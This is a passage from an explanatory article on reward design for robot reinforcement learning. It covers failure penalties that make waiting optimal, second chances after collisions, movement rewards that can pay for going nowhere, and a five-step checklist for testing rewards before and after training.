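Ni and colleagues switched the penalty on at full strength, so their result doesn't show whether a gradual increase would work better. The method also requires a place where early failures do no real harm, such as a simulator. It can't fix rewards that make waiting the best policy, as they do when G = 40 and F = 100. In that case, delaying the penalty would only make the robot stop trying later.

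### Continuing after a collision

Letting a robot continue after a collision speeds up early learning and can also improve the final policy. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, the robot received a reward of 10 for reaching its goal, a penalty of 10 for every collision, and a small reward for getting closer to the goal. The ordinary version restarted the environment after each collision, while the most successful version restarted it only after the second.

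Both versions treated a collision as the end of the episode when they updated their value estimates. The robot therefore had the same incentive to avoid collisions in both, and only its training experience differed. ReBound also changes the incentive.

Giving robots a second chance after a collision in training, instead of restarting every time, raised the average success rate over 10 training runs from 93% to 96% on the training map and from 74% to 80% on an unfamiliar one. In every test, a single collision counted as failure. The robots also reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% with at least 36.7% fewer training steps. Allowing 50 collisions produced worse results than restarting every time, probably because a stuck robot filled its stored experience with near-identical collisions.

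These gains come from better practice, so they don't remove the incentive to wait. Leaving aside the reward for getting closer, the break-even probability is still 50%, because the collision penalty equals the goal reward. The method also requires a robot that can recover from a collision, which the robot in the pit can't do.

### Rewarding movement

A reward for movement makes standing still less attractive, but it can also pay the agent for going nowhere. At each step, the car in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* earns

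|v| + |ω| + v cos θ,

where v is its speed, ω is how fast it turns and θ is the angle between its heading and the exit. The first two terms reward movement in any direction, and the third rewards movement towards the exit.

At full speed with the wheels fully turned, the first two terms add up to about 4.6 per step. A car that drove back and forth for a whole 500-step episode, earning this much at each step, would earn about 455 after discounting, nearly as much as the 500 for escaping immediately. In 22 steps it would earn enough to offset the penalty of 100 for a minor collision.

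The trained car escaped from 71.85% of unfamiliar dead ends, compared with 37.33% for the best of three conventional planners. It averaged 5.14 collisions per attempt, while that planner averaged 8.22. Without a comparison run that omitted the movement reward, these results can't show whether the reward prevented freezing or contributed to the collisions.

Rewarding progress avoids most of this problem. The robot in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* receives a reward proportional to the reduction in its distance from the goal. If it moves a metre closer and then a metre back, the two rewards cancel, apart from a small effect of discounting. But the robot loses reward whenever it has to move away from the goal to get around an obstacle.

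### Choosing and checking the rewards

A designer can catch many of these problems with a short calculation before training, and most of the rest by testing the trained policy on measures other than its training reward.

1. Calculate the return for doing nothing until the time limit. Include every reward and cost per step, any truncation penalty and the discount. Do the same for failing as quickly as possible and for moving about without making progress.
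2. Choose the lowest chance of success at which the agent should still try, and calculate the return of an attempt at those odds. If idling or failing quickly has a higher return, change the rewards before training.
3. Repeat the calculation with the success rate of an untrained agent. If only this comparison favours idling, the rewards may be right but the agent may never learn to try. Delaying the penalty or starting from successful demonstrations can help.
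4. Test the trained policy under the original objective, without the training rewards, discount or second chances after collisions. Record the rates of success, failure and timeout separately.
5. Change one setting at a time, train with several random seeds and compare all three rates.

Suppose the designer wants the robot to take the direct route when it has a 60% chance of success. With G = 40 and F = 100, the attempt has a return of −26 and waiting has a return of 0, so these rewards fail the check. With G = 200, the attempt has a return of 70. But a beginner that succeeds only 10% of the time would get −80 from an attempt, so it could still learn to wait. Without the failure penalty it would get 10, so there is good reason to add the penalty later.

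The separate rates matter because policies with the same score can fail in opposite ways. Two policies can each succeed in 60% of episodes, even if one crashes in all the rest and the other never sets off in them. One score in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* gives −1 for a collision, a timeout or a success on the last permitted step.

The three rates also show how a failure penalty has changed the policy. If failures fall by 10 percentage points and successes rise by 10, the agent has become more reliable. If timeouts rise by 10 instead, the agent fails less often but reaches the goal no more often. If successes fall as well, the penalty has made the policy too cautious.
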